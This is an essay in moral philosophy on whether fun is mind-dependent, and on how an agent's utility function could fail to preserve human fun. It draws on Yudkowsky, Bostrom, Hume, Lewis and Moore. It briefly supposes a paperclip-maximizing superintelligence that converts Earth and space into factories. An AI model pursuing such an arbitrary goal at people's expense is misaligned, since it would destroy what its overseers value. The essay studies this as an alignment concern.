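# Fun as a property of minds, and how a utility function can fail to preserve it

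## What the question asks and the ideas it uses

In his January 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, Eliezer Yudkowsky describes an imaginary mind that has almost all human values but doesn't dislike doing the same thing over and over. This mind works out the best experience it could have, replays it until the end of time, and rates the result as perfect. Yudkowsky thinks such a future would be close to worthless, but it is hard to say what, if anything, the mind has got wrong.

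A mind that endlessly replays one experience need not have any facts wrong. It may know that it has had the experience a billion times, have an accurate list of everything else it might do, and make no errors in its calculations. Nor does the repetition make it miserable. Yudkowsky rejects the common reply that so clever a mind would eventually notice that its goals were mistaken and rewrite them. To find its goals mistaken, the mind would need a standard by which they fall short, and it lacks the standard that condemns endless replaying.

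The page *Won’t it realize that its goals are boring?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a starker case, a machine that makes as many tiny titanium cubes as it can. According to the page, the machine is not giving wrong answers to the question of how to have fun, because none of the questions that drive it are about fun. That seems right for the cube-making machine but less obviously right for the replaying mind, which shares nearly all human values and so presumably asks something close to the human question. Yudkowsky stipulates that that mind's other values would not make it uneasy.

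Some respectable ethical theories come close to implying that the mind is right. In *The Saturation View*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2026) proposes a new theory of population ethics, the part of ethics that compares outcomes containing different people, partly because the existing theories favour repetition. His summary for the research organisation Forethought traces this to two principles that nearly all such theories accept. Pareto holds that an outcome is better if everyone is at least as well off in it and someone is better off. Anonymity holds that only levels of welfare matter, not who has them. Together, they imply that a thousand copies of one life with a welfare of 100 are better than a thousand very different lives with a welfare of 99 each. Taken far enough, the same reasoning implies that the ideal future is endless galaxies filled with repetitions of a single blissful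 experience.

MacAskill counts this as a defect in the theories. He considers repetition across many lives, while Yudkowsky considers it within one mind, but the puzzle is much the same in both cases: the whole looks poor even though every item in it gets the highest score. MacAskill credits Yudkowsky with an earlier version of the worry and traces the idea that variety has value back through Leibniz to Plato.

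### Two claims about fun

"Fun" here means whatever makes a life worth living, over the long run, for the one who lives it. It includes love, learning and difficult work as well as amusement. Yudkowsky claims that nothing is fun or beautiful independently of any mind. He also claims that a utility function, the rule by which an agent ranks possible futures, can fail to preserve fun, so an agent could follow its rule perfectly and produce a future with no fun in it.

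The claim that fun belongs to minds has two readings, and people slide between them.

Evaluator-dependence is the view that whether something counts as fun depends on whose standard we apply. For example, when a mind replays the same experience for the billionth time, the replay is excellent by that mind's standard but dreadful by the ordinary human one.

Experience-dependence is the view that fun exists only if some conscious being experiences it. On this view, a universe full of good games with nobody to play or watch them would contain no fun.

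If the replaying mind is conscious, it meets the requirement of experience, and any complaint against it has to come from an evaluator. A dispute over MacAskill's theory shows how the two readings can disagree. According to the forum post *The Reified Referent*, Elliott Thornley objected that nobody benefits from the variety MacAskill values, and MacAskill answered that his claim is about the pattern of value in the world, not anyone's experiences. Someone who thinks that every good must be part of somebody's experience will side with Thornley. Evaluator-dependence alone doesn't settle the dispute, because an evaluator can prefer a varied universe even if no inhabitant notices the variety.

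### Utility functions, with numbers

A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, and the agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers. Since agents rarely know for certain what their actions will lead to, they also need a way of getting from the numbers on outcomes to a choice between actions. The usual method is to multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability, given the action, and add up the results:

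Expected utility of action A = the sum, over all outcomes O, of utility(O) × probability(O given A)

The essay *Expected Utility Maximization*, on the website utilitarianism.net, uses the same definition, so the definition is not peculiar to Yudkowsky. His earlier essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* works through the example of a sister with pneumonia. Her living has utility 1 and her dying has utility 0. She has a 0.9 chance of living with penicillin and a 0.3 chance without it. The expected utility of giving penicillin is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and that of withholding it is 0.3, so the agent gives the penicillin.

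The same arithmetic describes the replaying mind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its best experience has a utility of 100 every time and that no other experience scores higher. Trying something new has an even chance of yielding an experience worth 90 or one worth 40, for an expected utility of 65, so the mind replays its best experience. A human in the same position might rate the thousandth replay at 5, and so would choose the new thing. The human and the mind agree about every probability and correctly follow the same procedure, but their utility functions differ in one entry, the value of the thousandth replay.

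Yudkowsky thinks that people go wrong by confusing utility, which applies to outcomes, with expected utility, which applies to actions. His example bears directly on fun. He imagines a philosopher who holds that everyone is selfish, so that a mother who says she cares about her son really wants the pleasant belief that he is doing well. But a mother might die pushing her son out of the path of a truck, and then she would have no pleasant beliefs. The philosopher replies that she acted because of the importance she attached to the decision. This changes the subject, because how strongly she favours an action is a matter of expected utility, and the original claim was about which outcomes she values. She has to picture her son alive in order to choose, but the outcome she is trying to bring about is that he actually lives.

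People can easily make the same mistake about fun. Even if judging requires a mind, it doesn't follow that a mind can judge only experiences to be good. An argument from evaluator-dependence to experience-dependence would need a further premise.

### Ends, means and paperclips

A terminal value is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental value is something the agent wants because it helps to get something else. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, another page from the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives fun and delicious food as examples of terminal goals. Its example of an instrumental goal is making plastic, which people do because plastic is useful.

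In the penicillin example, the utilities record the terminal values, and the instrumental values come from the probabilities. Someone who came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia would stop wanting to give it, but would still want the sister to live just as much. A terminal value can still be outweighed. If curing her would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, a loving brother might withhold the drug. He would still value her life for its own sake, but he is ranking whole outcomes, and the one in which she recovers and the Earth disappears ranks low.

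The distinction matters for the replaying mind because novelty could be either sort of value. A person who tries new things only to find better ones has no reason to continue after finding the best, unless they also value novelty for its own sake. Yudkowsky treats human boredom as valuing novelty for its own sake. In *In Praise of Boredom*, also from January 2009, he lists boredom, sympathy and consciousness as qualities and says that losing just one would remove most of the future's expected value, though he calls making such a list a fool's errand.

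The standard example of a mind with no terminal interest in fun is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined agent whose only terminal value is the number of paperclips. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early version in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He argued that a superintelligence, which he defined as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, could have a completely arbitrary goal. One that wanted paperclips would turn first the Earth and then growing portions of space into facilities for making them. The Alignment Forum's *Paperclip maximizer* page explains that paperclips were chosen because nobody is likely to build such an agent and nobody has strong feelings about paperclips, so the example isolates the point that a very capable agent could want something with no connection to human values.

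The maximizer is indifferent to fun, and might provide some if entertaining people got it more wire. But fun would have only instrumental value, and the entertainment would stop once the maximizer could get the wire with fewer resources.

Bostrom also described a subtler failure, which is closer to the replaying mind. A superintelligence might create a world that people today would judge desirable but that turns out to be a "false utopia", in which things essential to human flourishing are permanently lost. A sky full of paperclips is easy to recognise as a failure, but people might mistake perpetual bliss for success, especially if they had written "bliss" into the goal.

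### What "preserve" can mean

People who worry about preserving fun may have any of three tasks in mind, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others.

They may mean writing human values down correctly. Anyone who builds a powerful agent with an explicit goal has to specify that goal, and Bostrom's paperclip disaster begins when well-meaning programmers specify it wrongly. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky complains that the human brain mixes ends and means together, and that people can only work out which are which slowly and with many errors. The programmers would therefore have no complete account of human values to work from.

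They may mean passing values on to a successor, whether descendants or machines. Yudkowsky uses this sense in *Value is Fragile*, where he claims that a future without "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals" will contain almost nothing of worth. (Metamorals are, roughly, the standards by which people criticise and revise their morals.) He is happy to imagine a galactic civilisation of beings who look nothing like him, trade in goods he cannot picture and live lives he could never understand, so long as what they care about descends in the right way from what humans care about. Values can also be inherited without a written specification, as children inherit a good deal from their parents.

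Preserving fun may also mean keeping values while the people who hold them change. LessWrong's *Fun Theory* page considers humans who enhance their own minds and can edit what they want. They might choose to remove bloodlust, and they would probably want to keep curiosity and the love of learning. The page adds that they could use only the values they already had to make these choices. Preserving fun in this sense must allow it to change, since people would welcome some changes on reflection.

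Bostrom argues that an agent whose top goal is X has no reason to turn itself into an agent that wants Y if it sees that the change would make X less likely. A friendly agent can therefore be relied on not to deliberately rid itself of its friendliness. But the argument applies equally to a paperclip maximizer, so it is reassuring only if the agent's goal was right to begin with. Bostrom also concedes that it need not apply to humans, who have competing drives and ideals and perhaps no top goal. The agents most likely to keep their values are therefore those with a clear and explicit goal, unlike the creatures whose fun is at stake.

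### The Fun Theory sequence

Most of the argument comes from a series of blog posts that Yudkowsky wrote over about six weeks. The first post proper, "Prolegomena to a Theory of Fun", dates from 17 December 2008. According to the archive at GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading Less Wrong, he posted an index to the series on 25 January 2009 and a summary, "31 Laws of Fun", the next day.

The posts first appeared on Overcoming Bias and are now on Less Wrong, a forum that opened in 2009. The Alignment Forum's *Overcoming Bias* page describes Overcoming Bias as a group blog in those years. The blog's main contributors were Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. According to the Alignment Forum's *Original Sequences* page, Yudkowsky wrote essays on both sites from 2006 to 2009, and about half of them belong to thematic series he called sequences. The 2015 e-book *Rationality: From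 AI to Zombies* collects many, but not all, of the essays.

Yudkowsky wrote about fun for several reasons. Critics, including George Orwell, had remarked that no author seemed able to imagine a utopia where anyone would want to live, and Yudkowsky feared that people would not work towards a future they could not imagine enjoying. He also wanted to answer opponents of life extension, who argued that very long lives would be endlessly boring. Finally, he wanted to challenge attempts to explain why God permits evil. If one can describe how a benevolent designer would have arranged the world, even a designer who valued freedom and self-reliance, one can see that the actual world is not arranged that way.

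The purpose of the *Fun Theory* sequence that matters most here is its role in what Yudkowsky calls, in the short description on the sequence's page, the "complexity of value thesis", the view that what humans want has many parts and no short summary. *Value is Fragile*, published on 29 January, four days after the index, relies on that view. Near its end, Yudkowsky lists what his readers would probably want even from a very alien civilisation, such as sentient beings with enjoyable experiences that are not all the same, and refers them to the Fun Theory posts for a fuller explanation. The sequence describes the parts of fun, and the essay claims that losing a single part could ruin the future. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the essay doesn't prove this. He estimates that the case rests on three quarters of everything he had written for Overcoming Bias, and he asks readers to assume those arguments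 while he presents the conclusion.

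## How a judgement of fun depends on the mind that makes it

Pulp science-fiction magazines used to run covers on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. In *2-Place and 1-Place Words* (Read the Sequences), Yudkowsky imagines how an artist called Fred might defend such a picture. Fred argues that the monster can see that human women have soft skin and that its own kind have slimy scales. He says the monster may be an alien, but it isn't stupid, so it wouldn't make such a basic mistake about who is attractive.

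Fred's defence has the same form as the claim that a clever enough mind would notice that endless replaying is dull. Both treat the quality as something that any competent observer would see. Yudkowsky's diagnosis is that Fred has left out an input. Attractiveness depends on an admirer as well as on the one admired:

Sexiness: (Admirer, Entity) → a number from 0 upwards

Attractiveness is a two-place function, meaning it needs two inputs: the admirer and the one admired. Fred treats it as a one-place function whose only input is the woman. Because he leaves out the admirer, he never considers how the monster's biology would affect the answer. Yudkowsky compares this to asking whether a building is on the left side of the road regardless of which way anyone is travelling.

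Yudkowsky still allows for facts about attractiveness, because we can also say that each judge uses a different one-place function. He labels Fred's function Sexiness_20934 and the monster's Sexiness_72546. A full description of Fred's function would mention curves, skin texture and clothing, but not Fred. The woman scores 5 by Fred's function and 0.01 by the monster's, while a slime mould scores 3 by the monster's. Fred and the monster can agree on all three numbers. Fred uses Sexiness_20934 when he chooses whom to flirt with, but that is a separate fact about Fred.

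Currying, a programming technique, connects the two descriptions. The function plus normally takes two numbers, so plus(2, 3) gives 5. If we give it only the 2, it returns a new function that adds 2 to any number, so 7 becomes 9. In the same way, if we give Sexiness only Fred, it returns Sexiness_20934, which takes only the person being evaluated.

### The same analysis applied to fun

The table below compares an ordinary human with the replaying mind. As before, the scores are invented.

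| Mind | Thousandth replay of the best experience | A new game |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary human (H) | 5 | 90 |
| Replaying mind (R) | 100 | 90 |

The table is the two-place function Fun(mind, activity). Fixing the mind leaves one row, which is a one-place function: Fun_H for the human or Fun_R for the replaying mind. Fun_H gives the thousandth replay a 5, and anyone who knows enough about humans can check this. Even the replaying mind could study people and correctly predict that they would walk away from the thousandth replay. The human can likewise confirm that Fun_R gives the replay 100. All observers can therefore agree that the replay is dull by standard H, much as they can agree that a doorway is too low for someone two metres tall, but the human and the replaying mind still act on different rows.

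People can also be wrong about what they will find fun, because having a standard for fun doesn't mean knowing how it rates every activity. Someone may book a cruise, confident that they will love it, and hate every day of it.

Using one row per person is a simplification, though. The psychologist Draper (2001) observes in *Computers and fun* that a television programme may suit a sleepy viewer but bore the same viewer at a more alert time of day. People also have different motives for the same activity. A professional may play golf for money and fame, and a retired person for exercise and company. So the function's first input must be a mind in a particular condition, or the function needs another input for time and circumstances.

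Unlike attractiveness, fun also involves a player, who may be a different mind from the judge. A human who calls the replaying mind's life dreadful is applying a human standard to another mind's experience. Strictly, then, a judgement of fun depends on the judge, the player and the activity.

In *Artificial Fun*, Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2016) tried to map kinds of mind to kinds of fun. Their function takes only a mind and a piece of information. It returns "true" if the mind can efficiently turn the information into knowledge and either has never done so before (novelty fun), finds the process itself fun (process fun), or both. Otherwise it returns "false". A biologist who discovers a new beetle by her usual methods has novelty fun. Euler already knew from Euclid that there are infinitely many prime numbers, so when he found a different proof he could have had only process fun. Cleaning the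 dishes offers neither kind in their table.

They then imagine an infinite table with a row for every possible mind. One row would contain only "false", for a mind that never has fun, and another only "true", for a mind that always does. They suggest that if technology made it impossible for someone to be bored, even uninterrupted dishwashing would be continuous fun for that person.

Their formula doesn't quite fit these examples. As written, it counts any information that a mind can master and hasn't mastered before as fun for that mind, whatever its tastes. A first reading of a telephone directory would be fun for everyone able to read it, yet Ziesche and Yampolskiy remark that many novelties bore people. Only a mind that couldn't learn anything new would never have fun. They could repair the definition by adding that the mind must enjoy the novelty, but then the formula would assume what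 it was meant to explain. Their account identifies the right inputs but leaves most of the results unspecified, and they acknowledge that predicting which knowledge is fun for which mind needs further research.

### Older versions of the idea

The best-known statement of the idea comes from Hume's *Of the Standard of Taste*, which says that beauty is no quality in things and "exists merely in the mind which contemplates them". Hume is reporting a philosophy that concludes that every taste is as good as every other, though people often quote the line as his own view. He rejects the conclusion but accepts much of the premise. Later in the essay he grants that beauty belongs entirely to sentiment, and adds that certain qualities in objects are naturally fitted to produce that sentiment.

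Hume thought that anyone who ranked the poet John Ogilby with Milton would sound as absurd as someone claiming a molehill was as high as Tenerife. In his view, most critics judge badly because they lack delicacy, practice, good sense or a range of comparisons, or because they are prejudiced. For Hume, the true standard of taste is the joint verdict of the few without these faults, so it still depends on judges, but only on qualified ones. He also accepts that some differences in taste are blameless, such as preferring Ovid at twenty and Tacitus at fifty.

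Hume's true judges can correct a careless human reader, but they seem to have no authority over a mind of another kind, such as the replaying mind. That mind has none of the faults on Hume's list. It might be able to detect the faintest similarity between two experiences, and it could have had any amount of practice and comparison. It differs from us in what Hume calls "the original structure of the internal fabric", and he says that each creature has its own sound and defective states.

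The physicist E. T. Jaynes (1990), in *Probability Theory as Logic*, calls Fred's error the "mind projection fallacy", which means taking the products of one's own imagination for real properties of nature, or one's own ignorance for indeterminacy in nature. He mainly objects to treating randomness as a physical property. A deterministic program can produce data that look random to anyone who doesn't know its rule. He concludes that a statistical test can't detect randomness, just as it can't detect ugliness or foolishness, which exist only in the eye of the observer.

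In *Mind Projection Fallacy*, another essay on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky extends the idea to attractiveness. The brain seems to store a woman's attractiveness the same way it stores her height, so it feels like one of her properties. The Alignment Forum's *Mind Projection Fallacy* page gives the example of someone who enjoys chocolate, decides that it is inherently tasty and infers that everyone must like it.

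Projection explains how people could come to believe in mind-independent fun even if it didn't exist, but this doesn't show that it doesn't exist. People also use their minds to learn about length, and length is not a projection. Calling the belief in mind-independent fun a fallacy requires a separate argument that fun depends on minds.

Philosophers have worked out more careful versions, called response-dependent accounts, on which a thing has a property because it tends to produce a certain response in certain minds. *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 1999, first published in 1989) applies this approach to value. On its definition, a thing of the right kind is a value exactly when we would tend to value it in ideal conditions.

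*The Case against Evaluative Realism* (López de Sa, 2006) explains that for Lewis, valuing something is desiring to desire it. López de Sa gives the example of his own smoking. He often wanted a cigarette but also wanted to be rid of that want, so he desired to smoke without valuing it. Conditions are ideal when people have the fullest imaginative acquaintance with the thing that is possible for them. "We" refers to the people who share the speaker's dispositions on the matter.

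Lewis's theory suits the broad sense of fun better than simple enjoyment does. Someone might enjoy an evening at the slot machines but, after vividly imagining thirty years of such evenings, wish to lose the taste for them. The theory also allows that we can be wrong about what is valuable. Its weak point is the word "we", because people may not all respond alike. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, describes this nonconvergence as a recurring problem for dispositional theories. If "we" includes only people who respond alike, the theory gives a clear answer, but people in different groups may then mean different things when they seem to disagree.

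### A pill that makes a dull task enjoyable

Suppose everyone in another possible world has taken a pill that makes them love copying out columns of random digits. Is copying digits fun in that world?

On the flexible reading, "fun" means whatever the minds in a given world would enjoy there, so copying digits is fun in a world where people enjoy it. On the rigid reading, "fun" means what our present standard picks out, even in worlds where people have other tastes, so those people enjoy copying digits but it isn't fun. Someone can accept either reading without disputing any fact about what those people do or how they feel.

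In *2-Place and 1-Place Words*, Yudkowsky illustrates the same contrast with Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers is XYZ instead of H2O. Twin Earth has water if "water" means whatever the clear liquid in a given world is, but not if it means the substance in our own rivers. The first meaning takes the world as an input each time someone uses the word. The second has been curried, which means that its input is already fixed as our world, so it picks out H2O everywhere.

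López de Sa turns the contrast into a test, using the word "funny". He compares two definitions:

- Flexible: a thing is funny if and only if it is disposed to amuse us, when we are suitably attentive.
- Rigid: a thing is funny if and only if it is disposed to amuse us as we actually are, when we are attentive as we actually are.

Both definitions give the right answers in the actual world, but they give different answers for a world in which *The Simpsons* is unchanged and human comic sensibilities are completely different. Following the philosopher Gerald Lang, López de Sa thinks that few of us would seriously claim that the programme would still be funny there. If so, "funny" is flexible. He says the same of "tasty", "comfortable" and "cool". He argues that "good" is flexible too, though he acknowledges that people quite often report the opposite intuition about it.

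"Fun" falls between these cases. In the everyday sense it is like "funny", and most people would probably say that the digit-copiers are having fun. In the broad sense of what makes a life worth living, it is closer to "good", and the flexible answer is harder to accept. If a friend were about to take the pill and spend fifty years copying digits, you might well try to talk them out of it. Lewis himself writes that his theory doesn't quite imply that different things would have been values if our dispositions had been different, but that it comes "too close for comfort".

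The choice of reading matters a great deal to anyone who has to write down a goal. On the flexible reading, a planner who wants as much fun as possible can either provide better things to do or hand out pills, and the pills may be much cheaper. The rigid reading rules out the pills. But settling what the word means doesn't settle what to want. Someone who uses "fun" flexibly can still rank the world of digit-copiers low, by the standard they have now, and refuse the pill for that reason. (If a real person's tastes change, the old standard and the new one belong to the same person, which raises further problems.)

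Yudkowsky's view of morality is close to the rigid reading. He treats "right" as naming a fixed computation. A drug might change which computation people run, but it wouldn't change the answers the original gives. In *The Meaning of Right* he approaches the word "should" by asking how a certain cognitive algorithm feels from the inside. In *By Which It May Be Judged* he compares moral intuitions to the axioms of arithmetic. Even a rough mental image of "0, 1, 2, …" is enough to establish that a conversation is about numbers, and the intuition about dividing a pie equally likewise establishes that a conversation is about fairness. Several philosophers have suggested to him that this resembles rigid designation, in which a word refers to the same thing in every possible world. He replies that he doesn't see it that way, so the comparison is only approximate. Both views seem to have the same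 implication for the pill, because copying digits scores badly by the fixed standard whoever comes to love it.

One objection to this view is that people who argue about what is right usually assume they mean the same thing by the word. If each speaker's "right" refers to that speaker's own computation, people in some moral arguments are answering different questions. This is the problem of nonconvergence again. A computation can be fixed, and its answers as objective as those of arithmetic, even if some minds don't use it.

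### The case for mind-independent value

Some forms of value realism are more ambitious than others. López de Sa counts a value as real as long as it isn't flexible, so a property can involve human responses and still be real if its definition refers to humans as they actually are. Many philosophers think of colours this way. John McDowell compares values to colours because neither is "brutely there" independently of our sensibility, but both exist independently of any particular experience of them. A realist of this kind can say it is plainly true that copying digits isn't worthwhile. But the standard still comes from human sensibility, so the view is a rigid form of evaluator-dependence.

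A more ambitious realist thinks some lives are worth living and others are not, whatever standard anyone holds. The digit-copiers seem to be missing something, and would seem to be even if no undrugged person were left to notice. The realist's simple explanation is that copying digits was never worthwhile and the pill prevents people from seeing this. Changes of taste can also feel like discoveries. People who come to love opera often think they used to be missing something, and don't regard their old indifference as equally correct.

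The realist can be more definite by drawing on Michael Smith's rationalist theory. Smith (1989) begins with an uncontroversial requirement of reason, that we desire the means to our ends. He then considers a principle of limited altruism: if you can relieve someone's pain by doing something, then doing it is, other things being equal, desirable. If this principle is valid, someone who accepts the facts but denies the conclusion is reasoning badly, and so is someone who accepts the conclusion but has no desire to help. On Smith's theory, right actions are those that all rational creatures would want to do if they reasoned by such principles. A realist about fun would need a comparable principle about monotony, and could then say that the replaying mind is making a mistake.

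Smith doesn't claim to have shown that such principles are valid. If none are, he says, judgements that something is right are strictly speaking false, unless we revise our concept of rightness. He mentions a relativist version of the dispositional theory as one possible revision.

Aesthetic realists can draw on Hume's examples, whatever Hume himself concluded from them. Homer pleased audiences in Athens and Rome, and two thousand years later he still had admirers in Paris and London, despite changes of religion, government and language. Hume also retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste wine from a barrel. One says it is good apart from a slight taste of leather, and the other notices a taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong. A realist will say that good critics also detect something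 that is really there. Some realists also hold that beauty needs no audience, as G. E. Moore did when he imagined a beautiful world that nobody sees.

But the key proves only that the barrel contained iron and leather, not that a taste of iron makes wine worse. A creature that liked the taste of iron could accept every fact about the barrel and still want more of the wine. Homer's admirers were all human, so their shared nature explains their agreement at least as well as a beauty independent of minds would. Agreement between humans and minds with a quite different origin would be much stronger evidence of such a beauty.

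None of this refutes the ambitious realist. López de Sa concedes that his case rests on intuitions a realist may not share, and he doubts that either side has a stronger argument available. On the rigid reading, a whole drugged population can be wrong about what is worthwhile, because it is wrong by our present standard. But that reading doesn't allow for the thought that our present standard might itself be wrong in a way that no amount of human reflection would reveal. People who find that thought compelling have a reason to be realists. For those who don't, evaluator-dependence seems the better choice, since it explains both the agreements and the disagreements without a further kind of fact.

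### Whether intelligence would lead an agent to fun

If fun depends on the evaluator, intelligence alone need not lead an agent to value what humans find fun. A more intelligent agent can better predict what humans would enjoy, but it could learn Fun_H in perfect detail and still choose its actions by some other function, just as Fred's monster could calculate the woman's score by Fred's standard and still prefer the slime mould. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which Ziesche and Yampolskiy quote, makes the general claim that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. An intelligent agent might still care about human fun, for instance if it got its standard from humans.

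Realism would remove the worry only if a sufficiently intelligent agent would both discover the facts about what is worthwhile and be motivated by them. According to the philosopher J. L. Mackie, anyone acquainted with an objective good would pursue it, whatever their other desires, because the good would have "to-be-pursuedness" somehow built into it. Mackie found this so strange that he argued there are no objective goods.

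Many realists avoid Mackie's argument by denying that values must motivate. The moral realist David Brink objects to theories that make it conceptually impossible to recognise a moral consideration and remain unmoved. If facts about fun can also leave a mind unmoved, the replaying mind could learn that its billionth replay is objectively worthless and still begin the next one.

López de Sa argues that realists must give up the necessary link between value and motivation. He thinks it is necessarily true that we would desire anything good, given suitable reflection and a strong enough will. But this can be necessary only if what counts as good changes along with our dispositions. If goodness stays the same while our dispositions vary, then in some possible worlds we would not desire good things, however long we reflected. Lewis's theory connects value with motivation only for a person who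 belongs to the relevant "we" and meets several further conditions. An agent with different dispositions does not belong to that "we".

Smith's theory is more useful to the realist because it treats indifference to what one judges desirable as a failure of reason. Even so, a person can judge that they ought to help someone, feel no desire to do so and still be an excellent engineer. An artificial agent might combine the same skill and indifference on a larger scale. To be confident that intelligence would lead it to fun, we would need to know that whatever makes an agent good at planning also makes it want what it judges desirable, and we can't learn that from a theory of what "right" means.

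## Whether fun needs someone to experience it, and whether experience is enough

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought it would be irrational to create beauty in nature that nobody could ever contemplate. He didn't object to people calling beauty objective, since he thought they usually meant that one standard of beauty holds for all minds, not that beauty could exist without any relation to a mind. So someone could believe in an objective standard of taste and still agree with him that beauty nobody can contemplate isn't worth producing.

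Sidgwick thought that beauty and knowledge are worth seeking only so far as they contribute to happiness or to the perfection of human life, and he expected anyone who saw the alternatives clearly to agree. He knew that people don't always behave as if they do. An artist may work without thinking of an audience, and a scholar may care more about the growth of knowledge than about who possesses it.

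### Two worlds that nobody sees

G. E. Moore quotes Sidgwick in "Hedonism", the third chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), and replies by imagining two worlds. One contains whatever we most admire on Earth, such as mountains, sunsets and the sea, all in perfect proportion. The other is a heap of filth with no redeeming feature. No human being has ever seen either world or ever could, but Moore thinks it is better that the beautiful one should exist. He grants that in practice we should always put beauty for its own sake second, because some greater good is within reach. But if nothing better were possible, he says, we would have a positive duty to make the world more beautiful.

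Moore's example tests whether value depends on experience, not whether it depends on an evaluator's standards. He fills the ugly world with "everything that is most disgusting to us", so he already uses human taste to distinguish the two worlds. Someone who thinks beauty depends entirely on human standards can still prefer, by those standards, that the beautiful world exist even if no one ever sees it.

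It is hard to know how far to trust that preference, because we have to picture the worlds to compare them. Picturing a sunset is a little like seeing one, so we may be responding to the view we imagined. A defender of Moore can answer that a mother also has to picture her son alive before she decides to save him, but she still wants him to survive. However, the son's survival is good for him, and an unseen sunset has no such beneficiary.

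Moore soon lost confidence in his answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005), he said later in the same book that beauty on its own has little value, if any. He went further in *Intrinsic Value*, the last chapter of his *Ethics* (1912), writing that nothing seems to be an intrinsic good unless it contains both some feeling and some other form of consciousness, and that nothing seems to be intrinsically bad unless it contains some feeling. On that view, neither of his unseen worlds has any intrinsic value, so his reason for preferring the beautiful one no longer holds.

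Moore still didn't think that experience was all that mattered. Sidgwick had argued that because a world without pleasure would have no value, pleasure must be the only ultimate good. Moore replied that this assumes a whole can't be worth more than the sum of what its parts would be worth alone. He rejected the assumption, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his alternative as a formula:

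Value of the whole = a + b + c

Here a and b are the values the two parts would have alone, and c is the value added by their combination. Suppose, with invented numbers, that admiring an imaginary landscape is worth 10 and a real landscape that nobody sees is worth 0. If c is 40, admiring the real landscape is worth 50. Without the viewer, the value falls to 0. If the viewer only hallucinates the landscape, the value falls to 10. The philosopher Shepherd reads Moore as holding roughly this view, that evaluative experience is necessary but not sufficient for this kind of value in a mental life.

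If fun has the same structure, a future could lose most of its value either because nobody enjoys its real discoveries, or because its inhabitants enjoy the feeling of discovery without discovering anything.

### Discoveries that nobody enjoys

It is easier to believe that beauty can have value without minds than that fun can, because a sunset can happen without a spectator, while a game needs players. And if fun is whatever makes a life worth living for whoever lives it, fun can't exist without someone living that life.

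We can rerun Moore's thought experiment with two board games, one beautifully designed and one tedious, each lying on a lifeless planet where nobody will ever find it. Few people would feel any duty to bring about the planet with the better game rather than the other. We might call the better game fun, but only in the sense that someone would have fun if they played it.

An agent that does things is a more serious candidate for fun without experience. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky imagines one that has every aspect of human value except the value humans place on subjective experience. This "nonsentient optimizer" makes genuine discoveries, but nobody is there to savour them. Unlike the planet with the board game, its universe contains difficult problems and real successes. Yudkowsky judges it just as harshly, though, because he thinks a universe with no one to witness it might as well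 not exist. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom calls a future of this sort a Disneyland without children, meaning a society full of technological marvels with nobody there to benefit from them.

Yudkowsky doesn't quite know whether such an agent is possible, because consciousness still somewhat confuses him. Perhaps only a conscious mind could make discoveries of that order. In that case, a future full of discovery would also contain experience, though not necessarily enjoyable experience. If unconscious discovery is possible, anyone writing down a goal for the future has to ask for experience as well as discovery.

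Some people will feel that the optimizer's universe has some worth, because a proof of a great theorem may seem to matter even if nobody ever understands it. Sidgwick would have objected that knowledge can exist only in minds, and the question would then be whether the optimizer has a mind in the relevant sense. But even people who credit the optimizer with an achievement would find it odd to say that it was having fun.

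### Graeber's playful universe

In his *Baffler* essay *What's the Point If We Can't Have Fun?*, the anthropologist David Graeber suggests that fun may be much more widespread than the discussion so far implies. Beside a lake in the mountains, he and a friend once gave half an hour to a single inchworm. It hung from the tip of a grass stem, writhed about, jumped across to another stem and started again, apparently for no reason.

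Most biologists would look for a hidden purpose in apparent animal play, such as a search for prey or a mating ritual. Graeber thinks this is because they assume a scientific explanation must treat an animal as an economic actor pursuing its own interests. He cites observations of play in frogs, minnows, fiddler crabs, ants and possibly lobsters. He also cites the Russian naturalist Peter Kropotkin, who described birds flying in flocks just for pleasure and hares so keen on boxing that they sometimes approached foxes.

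Graeber then extends his argument beyond animals. He finds it hard to see how minds ever arose if our cells and our remote ancestors had nothing like a mind. He is drawn to panpsychism, the view that something like experience exists in rudimentary form at every level of matter. Physicists can predict how electrons tend to behave in aggregate but not which way a particular electron will jump. An electron also has no interests to pursue, not even survival. So if it acts freely, Graeber argues, it can only be acting for the sake of acting, which is the simplest form of play. He proposes a "principle of ludic freedom", on which the free exercise of a thing's most complex powers tends, at least in some circumstances, to become an end in itself. He claims only that this principle is at least as plausible as the orthodox story, in which a mindless universe suddenly produces poets and philosophers.

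The case for playful animals is much better than the case for playful electrons. An electron's unpredictable jump needn't be a choice, and a particle with no ulterior purpose may have no purpose at all. Even if Graeber is right about both, he hasn't shown that fun exists outside minds, because his argument requires the electron to have "something at least a little like experience". He would have shown that very small minds exist in many more places, which is consistent with the view that fun depends on experience.

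Even if electrons were playful, that would give us little reason to relax about the future. Paperclips are made of the same kinds of particles as people, so a galaxy of paperclips might contain about as much electron play as a galaxy of human beings. Something other than electron play must make the human galaxy better.

### The experience machine

The case for needing an experiencer looks fairly good so far. Whether experience is enough is more contentious, and most of the debate about it goes back to the philosopher Robert Nozick. In *The Experience Machine* (1974), he imagines that scientists could give you any experience you wanted by stimulating your brain. It might seem to you that you were writing a great novel or getting to know a new friend, while you were actually floating in a tank with electrodes attached to your head. If you were short of ideas, you could choose from a library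 of other people's experiences.

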